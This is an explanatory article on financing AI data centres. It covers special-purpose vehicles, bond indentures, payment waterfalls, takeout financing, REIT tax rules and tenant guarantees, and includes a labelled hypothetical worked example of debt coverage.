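# How AI data-centre leases are financed: special-purpose vehicles, REITs, tenant guarantees and GPUs as collateral

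## What has to be paid for, and who is involved?

AI data-centre lease financing means building and equipping data centres for artificial intelligence with money borrowed against future rent. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. Typically, a legally separate company owns the building or the computers, and a tenant signs a contract to use them for years. Lenders put up most of the cost and are repaid from the tenant's payments. If the tenant is young or short of cash, a richer company often promises to cover part of what it owes. The model is older than the AI boom, and *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, from the law firm White & Case, traces it to liquefied-gas projects. Data-centre deals now regularly run to tens of billions of dollars.

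### The site and the equipment

The cost of an AI data centre covers two kinds of asset that age at very different speeds. The first is the site, which includes the land, a grid connection, substations, the building and its cooling. The second is the equipment inside, which consists of servers containing GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) or Google's rival TPUs, and the networking that connects thousands of these chips.

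The industry measures the size of data centres in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a 200 MW campus. The building costs about $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion, and power works add roughly $0.4 billion. Equipment costs about $40 million per MW, or $5.6 billion with 70 per cent of the campus's capacity used for GPUs. The total is $8.2 billion, about one-third for the building and power works and two-thirds for the equipment.

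Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The same site costs closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. Published figures differ partly because they use different measures of power, and partly because they assume different generations of chip. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, compared with Nvidia's own $50–60 billion, and supposed that Nvidia was anticipating more expensive chips.

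Site costs are rising. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives $14–16 million per MW for the most demanding builds of mid-2026. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports a wider range from another property firm, Cushman & Wakefield, of $8.9–23.3 million per MW excluding chips. Land makes up only 7 per cent of a budget without chips, and power infrastructure 21 per cent. A fair working figure for late 2026 is $13–16 million per MW for the site and $30–40 million per MW for the equipment.

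Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October 2026 that about 65 per cent of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

How long the equipment lasts matters a good deal to anyone lending against it. In a cost model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI assumes that every dollar spent on servers must earn back about 24 cents a year, against 13 cents for a dollar spent on the building. The estimated total is $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. That would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. No large fleet of today's AI chips has been in use long enough to show how long they last, so lenders have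 to guess, and they usually make separate loans against buildings and chips.

### The parties

Demand starts with AI labs, which train large models and sell access to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) note that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and buy their computing from others. Small customers pay for computing by the GPU-hour at published prices, while large ones negotiate contracts that commit them to a minimum spend.

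They buy from two kinds of cloud company. Hyperscalers are very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle; the first three hold 65 per cent of the world cloud market. Hyperscalers own many of their data centres but increasingly rent others. Neoclouds are younger firms, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, whose main business is renting out GPU computing. A neocloud commonly leases a building, runs the machines in it and sells the computing power to a lab or a hyperscaler.

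The developer becomes the landlord once the data centre is built. Developers contribute a site, permits, construction managers and, above all, electricity. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, had power connections that AI companies would otherwise have waited years for. According to CBRE, some landlords lease large amounts of space to tenants with weak credit, while others lease only to the biggest technology companies. The anchor tenant is the one whose lease the financing depends on.

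Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom sell the equipment. Broadcom and Google both gain when labs install more TPUs, and both have recently agreed to absorb losses if certain customers stop paying, a promise known as a backstop.

Equity investors, often infrastructure or private-equity funds, buy ownership of a project. They are paid only after the lenders and take the first losses if the project fails, but they keep all the remaining cash. Banks supply construction loans, usually for a few years, and many expect to be repaid by longer-term lenders when the building is finished and let. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the largest American banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion, a sum that includes exposure to large technology firms and utilities as well as data centres (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

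Private credit funds raise money from institutions, negotiate loans directly with borrowers and generally hold them until repayment. Borrowing from them costs more than borrowing from a bank, but they move faster and accept more unusual terms. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, found that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, or nearly 8 per cent of all private credit. Insurers owe their policyholders money decades from now, so they want assets that pay steadily until then, such as twenty years of rent from a financially strong tenant. White & Case describe lawyers combining terms from property loans and project loans, partly to attract insurers.

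### The terms of a deal

A lease gives a tenant the use of property or equipment for a set period in exchange for rent. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance, so increases in those costs do not reduce the rent available to pay the landlord's lenders. A take-or-pay contract similarly protects a computing provider's income, because the customer pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it.

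Collateral is property that lenders may seize and sell if the borrower fails to pay. A loan with recourse to the parent company also lets lenders claim against the parent's other assets, while a non-recourse loan limits them to the borrower and its collateral. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats limited-recourse construction loans as central to data-centre financing. Under these loans, the parent is liable only for specific obligations, such as finishing the building. The borrower is normally a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to own one project or pool of assets and borrow against it alone.

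Lenders also write covenants, or conditions the borrower must keep, into the agreement. A covenant may require the borrower to hold cash in reserve, or bar it from paying its owner until certain tests are met or from changing the lease without the lenders' consent. A borrower can break a covenant without missing a payment, which gives lenders a chance to step in early.

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA downwards. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade. Anything lower is high yield, or junk, and many insurers and pension funds can buy little of it. Lower-rated borrowers pay a higher spread, which is the interest charged above a benchmark such as the yield on US government bonds. Lenders quote spreads in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point. White & Case put private credit at 150–200 basis points above a bank's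 construction loan, so a borrower pays an extra $15–20 million a year on $1 billion for the speed and flexibility.

Loan spreads are supposed to measure risk. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies almost the same spread as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark compared with 6.1, even though stock investors were valuing AI companies as if they would make extraordinary profits. They argued that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. However, the average AI loan in their data was only $169 million, so the comparison applies more to ordinary AI and cloud firms than to billion-dollar campuses.

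### One dollar from lab to bondholder

Anthropic's use of Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf site in New York State, is an example of the chain. Epoch AI traced it in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Anthropic's actual computing prices are private, but the forum post *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) gives yearly costs for a gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity: $6–7 billion for hardware, $1–2 billion for buildings and power systems, and $2–2.5 billion for electricity and upkeep. At the midpoints of these ranges, and ignoring everyone's profit, about 63 cents of each dollar Anthropic spends on computing would go to hardware, 22 cents to electricity and upkeep, and 15 cents to buildings and power systems.

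The 63 cents goes to an equipment vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which has arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. (Where a neocloud owns the chips, the lab pays the neocloud, which repays its own equipment lenders.) Anthropic pays the 15 cents for the site to Fluidstack, which supplies the data-centre space and operates the systems. Fluidstack rents the buildings from TeraWulf's project companies, the SPVs that own them, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice by five years. The project companies use the rent to pay interest and principal on $3.2 billion of bonds, and TeraWulf, as their owner, has a claim on what remains.

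The bonds carry 7.75 per cent interest, which on the full amount comes to $248 million a year, or about $660,000 for each of the site's 378 MW of critical IT load (the power available to the computers). Bondholders lent the money before the buildings existed. Fluidstack starts paying rent only as each building is delivered, and until then investors depend on TeraWulf to finish construction.

Anthropic owes these bondholders nothing directly. If it stopped paying, they would be affected only if Fluidstack then failed to pay the rent. Google could then pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In exchange for this promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Epoch AI suggests that the 7.75 per cent rate reflects both the risk of construction delay and the conditions on Google's support. That seems right, because Google's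 promise takes effect only when the corresponding lease begins, so it doesn't protect bondholders if the building never opens.

### From cash to debt

Large technology companies used to have little need for these financing arrangements, because they earned more than they could spend and built data centres out of the surplus. But capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing at about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow at roughly 23 per cent, according to an Epoch AI analysis that The Decoder reported in *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

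The four companies' combined capital spending appears to have overtaken their operating cash flow on schedule. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in that quarter, by Fitzgerald's count, up 84 per cent from about $114 billion a year before, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese round-up of the quarter's accounts, puts free cash flow, which is operating cash flow less capital spending, at minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft. Together, the four companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow by about $26 billion.

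A single quarter's figures can mislead, because Alphabet's includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the companies do not all define capital spending the same way. Over the previous twelve months the four still had $62 billion of free cash flow between them, though that was down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P expects six of the largest builders to run negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027.

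So the five largest hyperscalers borrowed, selling $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with a yearly average of about $28 billion from 2020 to 2024. The Chinese financial site 金融界 quoted these Bank of America figures in *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026). By mid-August 2026 hyperscalers had sold nearly $220 billion more, and buyers were becoming more selective. The Federal Reserve's broader measure, which includes other companies, passed $680 billion by October, as EconoTimes reports in *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The total for all of 2023 was $130 billion. Even the broader measure leaves out some privately placed debt.

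Companies can instead sell new shares, as Alphabet recently did to raise $85 billion, but Aldasoro and colleagues argue that this dilutes existing owners and is poorly suited to long-lived, asset-heavy projects. Neoclouds and labs never had much surplus cash to spend. Anthropic, for example, had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025.

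Debt pays for a larger share of buildings and power than of equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that outside capital would cover more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need between 2025 and 2028, with about 60 per cent of the total coming from equity and 40 per cent from debt. Hyperscalers put much of their own money into equipment, while outside lenders concentrate on buildings and power, where he expects debt to reach 70–80 per cent of the asset's value.

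Companies' commitments also go beyond the bonds and loans they report as debt. The Federal Reserve found more than $1 trillion in leases that had been signed but had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and other contract commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the combined $3 trillion to seven companies. These sums are mostly undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow, and they should not simply be added to the debt. But a landlord can start borrowing once a lease is signed, years before the tenant moves in or records the rent as a liability.

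## How does a special-purpose vehicle turn rent into bonds?

A developer with a signed lease has been promised rent but usually has no building yet. To borrow against the future rent, the developer puts the lease, land, permits and construction contract into a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows the money. Two public contracts show in detail how this works. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the indenture (the contract between a bond's issuer and its buyers) for a campus in Abernathy, Texas. Applied Digital's *Indenture* (2026) covers bonds for a building in Ellendale, North Dakota, that the company is developing for CoreWeave.

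### Setting up the vehicle

On 26 September 2025 Abernathy Data, the landlord, signed a lease with a subsidiary of Fluidstack. Three days later Abernathy Data signed a construction contract. In December its parent, Flash Compute, sold $1.3 billion of bonds paying 7.25 per cent, which Abernathy Data guaranteed. Flash Compute belongs to a holding company owned 50.1 per cent by TeraWulf and 49.9 per cent by Fluidstack, so the tenant's group owns almost half of the landlord.

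A vehicle is bankruptcy-remote if it is set up so that trouble at its parent is unlikely to pull it into bankruptcy. One risk is that the parent's creditors could persuade a court to pool the vehicle's assets with the parent's, which the separateness covenants in both indentures are meant to prevent. The vehicle may not mix its money with its affiliates' money, guarantee their debts or pledge its assets for them. It must present itself to the public as a separate company and correct anyone it knows to be mistaken about this. It may run only this project and later ones that meet set conditions. It may not hire employees, so other companies do the work under contract.

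The parent could also put a healthy vehicle into bankruptcy, because a filing stops lenders from seizing collateral and gives the whole group time. Both indentures bar the vehicle from filing, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise never to go bankrupt. Property lenders therefore often require an independent director, supplied by an outside firm, whose vote the vehicle needs before it can file. Neither indenture's separateness covenants require one, although the vehicles' founding documents could.

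Independent directors cannot always keep a vehicle out of its parent's bankruptcy. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties went bankrupt in 2009, it replaced the independent managers of some of its vehicles and took solvent vehicles into bankruptcy with it. A New York court let the filings stand but did not merge the vehicles' assets. Each mall's lenders therefore kept their own collateral, though they had to wait to enforce their claims.

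Separateness does not protect the vehicle if its own tenant fails. The Ellendale vehicle has one building and one lease, so it would have no other rent if CoreWeave stopped paying.

The separation also protects the parent. The holding company above Flash Compute does not guarantee the bonds, so bondholders can claim only the campus, the lease and the vehicle's cash. The holding company has promised only to provide up to $100 million to finish the building if construction money runs out, and it has put that sum in a locked account. The bitcoin miner Cipher made a broader promise for its Barber Lake site in Texas. In Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025), the parent company agrees to fund the vehicle as necessary to complete the project, with no stated cap.

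### The lenders' hold on the lease

The vehicle pledges its property, its bank accounts and, most importantly, its lease to a collateral agent, a trust company that holds the security for all the bondholders. Under a collateral assignment of the lease, the vehicle continues to act as landlord, but after a default the agent can collect the rent and enforce the lease in its place. The vehicle's owner usually pledges its shares in the vehicle too, which lets lenders take over the whole company at once.

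According to ArentFox Schiff, lenders to a developer's holding company typically have the right to approve material changes to key project contracts. Bondholders have weaker protection. Applied Digital's vehicle may not end or amend the lease in a way that materially harms bondholders, but the vehicle itself decides, in good faith, whether a change would do so.

Holders of 30 per cent of the Ellendale bonds can give notice of a broken covenant, and the vehicle then has 60 days, or at most 90, to fix the breach. If it fails to do so, they can demand immediate repayment. A majority of holders can cancel the demand, unless the vehicle has missed a payment. Holders who take part must declare that they would not gain from a default, for example through credit insurance.

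Losing the Ellendale lease would also become a default unless the vehicle signed a comparable lease with another qualifying tenant within six months. It would have twelve months if, by the six-month mark, it had a letter of intent from a tenant and a full reserve account. In the meantime, it could make only a few kinds of payment to its owner.

### The order of payment

Rent goes into an account that lenders control, called a lockbox, and leaves it in a fixed order, which financiers call the waterfall. Ordinary high-yield bonds give the issuer much more freedom with its cash, as White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) explains. At Abernathy the order is:

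1. operating expenses, and rent on the land, which the vehicle does not own;
2. interest and principal on the bonds, and any top-up the reserve account needs;
3. the campus operator's fee;
4. anything else the indenture allows, including some payments to the owners.

Ellendale's payment order is shorter, without the land rent or the operator's fee. In both deals, the tenant's electricity payments can stay outside the order because the vehicle only passes them on to the utility.

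In both indentures, the operating expenses paid in the first step include capital spending and sums due under contracts with the parent's other companies, so some money can reach the owner's group before bondholders are paid. At Abernathy, larger dealings with affiliates have to be on fair terms, which limits how much can leave this way. Neither indenture requires anyone independent to monitor the accounts or the waterfall, not even the trustee, which represents the bondholders.

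Abernathy's lockbox arrangements are meant to extend to Fluidstack's own customer. That customer would pay the rent portion of its bill into a locked account, from which money could go only to the vehicle or, after a default, to the collateral agent. This would stop Fluidstack from spending the rent on something else, but the vehicle has promised only commercially reasonable efforts to set it up.

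Many of these bonds also give holders a claim on surplus cash. At Abernathy and Barber Lake, the vehicle may have to offer, twice a year, to buy back bonds with half of the cash left after debt payments. The Barber Lake offer is at face value, so holders have little reason to accept it while the bonds trade above that price. It therefore matters mainly once investors have begun to doubt the project. Applied Digital's indenture does not require such an offer.

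Reserve accounts cover gaps in the rent, the longest of which is the construction period. The Ellendale vehicle set aside $129 million of the bond money to pay interest during construction and $81 million as a debt service reserve. The bond issue totalled $1.59 billion, according to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At 7 per cent, interest is about $111 million a year, so the two accounts, which took about 13 per cent of the bond money, hold nearly 23 months' worth. If the vehicle draws on the reserve, it normally has 15 business days to refill it.

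Abernathy started with $149 million in reserve, enough for the first three interest payments and the first repayment of principal. After construction, the reserve must hold at least $90 million, a little under a year's interest. Neither Abernathy nor Barber Lake has to repay any principal until its campus is complete.

The indentures also limit further borrowing. The Ellendale vehicle can add debt for another project only if total debt stays at or below 74 per cent of cost and two rating agencies confirm that its credit rating would not fall. Abernathy's limit is 70 per cent.

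### From construction loan to takeout

Traditionally, a bank first lends for construction. The vehicle draws the loan in stages as the builders' bills arrive, so it pays interest only on what it has borrowed. At this stage, the lender mainly worries about whether the developer can finish the building and secure power and permits.

A property has stabilised once the building is open and rent is arriving predictably. Lenders then focus on the tenant's credit and the years left on the lease, and the vehicle can replace its construction loan with longer-term, usually cheaper debt, known as takeout financing.

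QTS, a developer backed by the investment firm Blackstone, raised $4.6 billion in this way in April 2026 for a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, where Microsoft is a tenant. According to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale Draws $12.5 Billion Demand* (2026), the money was for refinancing the project's credit facilities and for other purposes, including payouts. QTS sold the bonds, which were investment grade, while it was still developing the campus, so a takeout can happen before construction is finished.

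The oldest form of takeout is a private placement, in which the vehicle sells its debt directly to a few institutions, often life insurers, that expect to hold it for decades. Rule 144A bonds are easier to trade. As The Information explains, the vehicle sells them to investment banks, which immediately resell them to institutions managing at least $100 million. Those institutions can trade the bonds among themselves, although they are not registered for public sale.

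Registration would require much fuller disclosure. Buyers of a 144A bond may see accounts only for the vehicle, not its parent. Some bond indices exclude private placements and some funds cannot hold them, which leaves fewer possible buyers. Even so, data-centre developers and neoclouds sold $71.9 billion of these securities in 26 deals between May 2025 and the summer of 2026.

Securitisation turns a finished building's income into bonds. In an asset-backed security (ABS), the owner moves several operating data centres and their leases into a bankruptcy-remote vehicle, often a master trust that can add buildings and issue more bonds later. ArentFox Schiff put the usual debt at 65–70 per cent of the property's value. Many ABS deals include a cash trap, which holds money back from the owner when income falls too close to the debt payments. A commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS) is paid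 from mortgages on specific buildings, sometimes a single campus with a single borrower. Adding or swapping buildings is harder in a CMBS, and its value depends more on property appraisals. Issuers commonly sell ABS under Rule 144A as well, so "144A" describes how a bond is sold, not the assets backing it.

### Bonds for buildings that do not exist yet

Since 2025 many developers have sold bonds before construction was far along, and some have used a bank loan only as a short bridge. Applied Digital's vehicle agreed a $300 million bridge loan with Goldman Sachs on 1 May 2026 and issued the Ellendale bonds, which were to repay it, on 16 June. Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing $2.35 Billion of Senior Secured Notes* describes an earlier 9.25 per cent bond from another Applied Digital vehicle that would pay off a credit agreement from February 2025 and fund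 two more buildings on the same campus.

Banks that make construction loans prefer developers with a track record, and a former bitcoin miner's new vehicle has none. One banker told The Information that 144A was a "market of necessity". Developers also use 144A bonds because they can borrow more. Project-finance loans typically stop at 60–80 per cent of a project's cost, while some 144A bonds have reached 90–95 per cent. But the vehicle receives all the money on the first day and pays interest on all of it from then on, which is why it needs such a large interest account.

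An SPV issues a single-tenant data-centre bond and repays it from one tenant's rent. Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026), in *AI Infrastructure From Zero to $100B and Beyond*, distinguish these bonds from neoclouds' GPU-backed loans. The bond issuers own powered shells, which are buildings with electricity but no computers. Gorbounov and Amdekar had found 11 single-tenant bonds by early May 2026.

By the autumn, Morgan Stanley had counted at least 20 of these bonds in the high-yield market, 董 reported. They were worth $45.6 billion and financed 4,063 MW of critical IT load. Each came from one vehicle and was backed by one tenant's rent. The average bond was about $2.3 billion and financed about 200 MW, or $11.2 million of debt per MW. CoreWeave is a tenant behind seven of the 20, which total $14.1 billion. Fluidstack leases with Google's backing support another $11.9 billion.

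Data-centre developers and neoclouds sold $37 billion of junk bonds for US data centres between January and mid-October 2026, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarises a Forbes article.

A strong tenant does not make the bond investment grade. Until the building opens, bondholders still depend on a newly formed company to finish it. In February 2026 the developer Tract Capital sold $3.8 billion of high-yield bonds for a 200 MW data centre in Storey County, Nevada, whose tenant is an investment-grade hyperscaler, according to Tract's lawyers, Milbank (2026). In May it sold another $4.6 billion for a second 200 MW site, also with an investment-grade tenant, Milbank announced. The two sales total $8.4 billion, the same amount that Morgan Stanley attributes to Nvidia as tenant. Tract's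 debt comes to $21 million per MW, almost twice the average for the 20 bonds. Some of the money pays for an electrical substation, but a strong tenant probably also helps a developer borrow more per megawatt.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer builds a 100 MW data centre at $12 million per MW, including interest during construction, for a total of $1,200 million. The vehicle borrows 85 per cent of this (the loan-to-cost ratio), or $1,020 million, and the owner puts in the other $180 million. The tenant signs a 15-year triple-net lease at $156 million a year, all of which is available for debt payments. The vehicle repays the debt, at 8 per cent interest, in 15 equal yearly payments.

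The yearly payment is the debt multiplied by r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−15), where r is the interest rate. At 8 per cent, the payment is about $119 million. Interest makes up $82 million of the first year's payment and $9 million of the last year's.

The debt service coverage ratio is the yearly income available for debt payments divided by the payments due, here 156 ÷ 119, or about 1.31. Rent could fall by 24 per cent before the vehicle could no longer meet its debt payments. The table shows how the ratio changes with the interest rate, and what happens if the vehicle borrows 95 per cent of the cost instead.

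| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Coverage | Left for the owner each year | Coverage at 95% loan-to-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $105 million | 1.49 | $51 million | 1.33 |
| 8% | $119 million | 1.31 | $37 million | 1.17 |
| 10% | $134 million | 1.16 | $22 million | 1.04 |

Vehicles have paid rates across this range. Cipher's Stingray vehicle, which reportedly has a lease with Amazon, borrowed $810 million at 6 per cent (Particle.news, *Cipher Subsidiary Prices $810 Million of Secured Notes*, 2026). Cipher Mining (2026) announced in February that another of its vehicles, Black Pearl, had priced $2 billion of bonds at 6.125 per cent. Galaxy Digital pays 9.875 per cent on bonds for a Texas campus that CoreWeave will rent.

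The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that a CoreWeave loan from August 2026 requires coverage of at least 1.35, which gives a sense of what lenders consider safe. The comparison is loose because that loan finances computing equipment, not a building, but the example meets this minimum only at 6 per cent.

Owners still have a good reason to borrow as much as they can. At 8 per cent interest and 85 per cent loan-to-cost, the owner gets $37 million a year on $180 million of equity, a return of about 20 per cent. At 95 per cent, it gets $23 million on $60 million, a return of about 38 per cent, but coverage drops to 1.17. 董 reports that the bonds of mid-2026 cluster at a loan-to-cost of 85–95 per cent, so the newest have the thinnest cushion. Some owners take money out before the building is finished. About $61.5 million of the Stingray bond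 was to reimburse the owner for equity it had already put in.

A real deal from September 2026 has both higher rent and higher debt than the example. An affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl and its partners raised $1.1 billion for 76 MW near Richmond, Virginia, at a yield of 9.25 per cent, as 赵 describes in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. CoreWeave has leased all of it for 15 years for $2.94 billion, an average of $196 million a year. That is $2.6 million per MW, compared with $1.56 million in the example. If the vehicle repaid the debt in equal annual payments over 15 years at 9.25 per cent, it would owe about $138 million a year, and average coverage would be about 1.4. Rents often rise over a lease, so coverage could be lower in the early years. S&P rated the bond BB−, three steps below investment grade, and named the reliance on a single speculative-grade tenant as a key risk.

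The example is less risky than most real deals in one respect, because its debt lasts as long as its lease. The Richmond and Abernathy bonds both mature in five years, but Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* gives Abernathy's lease as 25 years, with $9.5 billion of contracted revenue. Rent repays only part of the debt before the bonds mature, so the vehicle has to refinance the rest. News Quantified's *TeraWulf and Fluidstack joint venture plans $1.275B secured note offering* summarises an early projection that Abernathy's debt would fall from $1.275 billion to about $700 million over five years.

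Suppose the hypothetical data centre had a five-year bond with the same repayment schedule, and construction took two of those years. The vehicle would make three payments and still owe $898 million at maturity. Issuing an ABS for 70 per cent of the building's value would raise enough to repay that only if the building were worth at least $1,283 million.

The building's value depends on what investors will pay for the rent. If they want yearly rent equal to 10 per cent of the price, the building is worth $1,560 million and the new debt could reach $1,092 million, more than the vehicle needs. If they want 13 per cent, the building is worth what it cost and the new debt would be $840 million, leaving the vehicle $58 million short. The new debt would just cover the vehicle's needs at a little over 12 per cent.

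The building's age, like the tenant's credit, can push the figure up. White & Case warn that older data centres may need new power and cooling systems for newer chips, and that tenants may prefer to move to a more modern site when their leases end. If the new loan fell short, the owner could pay the difference or ask the bondholders for more time. Because the debt is non-recourse, it could also hand them the building.

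## What part do real estate investment trusts play?

Instead of refinancing bonds that are falling due, a developer can sell the finished building, repay the debt and spend the profit on its next site. The buyer is often a real estate investment trust (REIT), a property-owning company that pays little or no corporate tax if it distributes most of its income and meets certain tests on what it owns and earns. Those tests suit buildings with long leases but almost entirely exclude GPUs, which helps explain why the buildings and the GPUs inside them usually have different owners.

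### The tax rules

An ordinary American corporation pays 21 per cent federal tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax on their dividends. A REIT can deduct its dividends from its taxable income, so it owes no corporate tax on the profit it distributes. Its shareholders pay their ordinary income-tax rate on most of those dividends but can deduct a fifth of them first. *REIT All About It*, a guide by the law firm Paul Hastings, puts the resulting top federal rate at 29.6 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

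Suppose the owner of a building earns $100 in rental profit and pays out whatever is left after any corporate tax. Before state taxes and the surtax on investment income, a top-rate investor keeps about $63 if the owner is an ordinary corporation and about $70 if it is a REIT. A pension fund that pays no tax keeps $79 from the corporation and all $100 from the REIT.

In return, a REIT must distribute at least 90 per cent of its taxable income each year, excluding capital gains (Tax Notes, *Sec. 857 Taxation of real estate investment trusts and their beneficiaries*). Taxable income is usually lower than cash flow because the REIT deducts depreciation, so it can keep some cash. It cannot keep much, and it pays for most of its growth by borrowing or selling new shares.

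The neighbouring section of the U.S. Code sets the main tests:

- At least 75 per cent of the REIT's gross income must come from property, mainly rent and mortgage interest. At least 95 per cent must come from those sources plus other dividends and interest.
- At least 75 per cent of its assets must be property, cash or government securities.
- No more than 25 per cent of its assets can be securities of taxable REIT subsidiaries, which are companies that it owns and that pay ordinary corporate tax.

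A REIT's taxable subsidiary can do things the REIT cannot, such as own computers or sell services beyond a landlord's usual work. The U.S. Congress (2025) raised the limit on these subsidiaries from 20 to 25 per cent of a REIT's assets for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, restoring an earlier limit. DLA Piper's *REIT Tax News* (2025) names data centres among the sectors that may benefit. The change is too small to bring many GPUs into REITs. A REIT with $40 billion of assets could put another $2 billion into its subsidiaries, enough to equip about 50 MW at $40 million per MW, or somewhat more if the subsidiaries also borrowed from outsiders.

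### Why the chips stay outside

Under US Treasury tax rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), rent for equipment let with a building, such as computers, counts as property rent only if it is no more than 15 per cent of the year's total rent under the lease. Above that limit, none of the equipment's share counts. The tax code divides the rent between building and equipment in proportion to their market values.

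A landlord that let a whole AI data centre, including its equipment, would far exceed the 15 per cent limit on equipment rent. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus, the building and power works cost $2.6 billion and the equipment $5.6 billion. If one landlord let all of it to one tenant, and market values matched costs, 68 per cent of the rent would be for equipment. The other 32 per cent would count as property rent, but a REIT must get at least 75 per cent of its income across its whole business from property. To stay within the 15 per cent limit, the landlord could own about $460 million of equipment, a twelfth of what the campus needs. A REIT that fails the income tests without reasonable cause loses its tax status and normally cannot regain it for five years.

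In a worked example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of real property* (2017) treats a data centre's electrical, cooling and fire-suppression systems as parts of the building, although they are much heavier than an office would need. A REIT can therefore own the whole site, while a neocloud, a hyperscaler or a separate equipment vehicle owns the servers.

The rent rules also limit how far a REIT can share in a tenant's success. Rent that depends on the tenant's net profit does not qualify, although rent set as a percentage of its revenue can. Rent from a tenant in which the REIT owns 10 per cent or more, by votes or value, normally does not qualify either. Without that rule, a company could put its buildings in a REIT and have its own operating business pay inflated rent, turning taxable profit into untaxed rent. Under this rule, a REIT that wants shares in a young neocloud as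 well as its rent has to keep its stake below 10 per cent.

### Listed and private trusts

The two largest listed data-centre REITs are Equinix and Digital Realty. Equinix mainly lets small spaces, and connections between them, to thousands of customers. Digital Realty does the same and also lets large blocks of capacity to hyperscalers. Buildings for hyperscalers are expensive and REITs retain little of their income, so both companies have brought in partners. In 2024 Equinix agreed a joint venture of more than $15 billion with Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and Canada's CPP Investments, and took only a quarter of the equity.

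A REIT can buy out its partner once the buildings are full. In June 2026 Digital Realty announced that it would buy Blackstone's 64 per cent interest in three fully let data centres in Northern Virginia, totalling 288 MW. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026) gives the value of the whole portfolio as $7.8 billion and the price of Blackstone's interest as $3.5 billion, with $1.2 billion to be paid in cash and $2.3 billion in Digital Realty shares. Paying partly in shares reduces the cash Digital Realty needs and gives Blackstone's funds an asset that is easier to sell than an interest in three buildings.

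Private REITs have no stock-market listing and are usually part of an investment fund. A pension fund or university endowment that owns debt-financed buildings through a partnership generally owes tax on part of the income, and a foreign investor may have to file American tax returns. If the fund puts a REIT between its investors and the buildings, the investors receive dividends instead of rent and avoid much of this tax and paperwork. A REIT must have at least 100 shareholders, so fund managers commonly sell small preferred stakes to about 100 individuals.

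QTS, the developer of Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, was a listed REIT until Blackstone's funds bought it for about $10 billion in 2021. It no longer has a share price, so outsiders have to judge its financial health mostly from its bonds.

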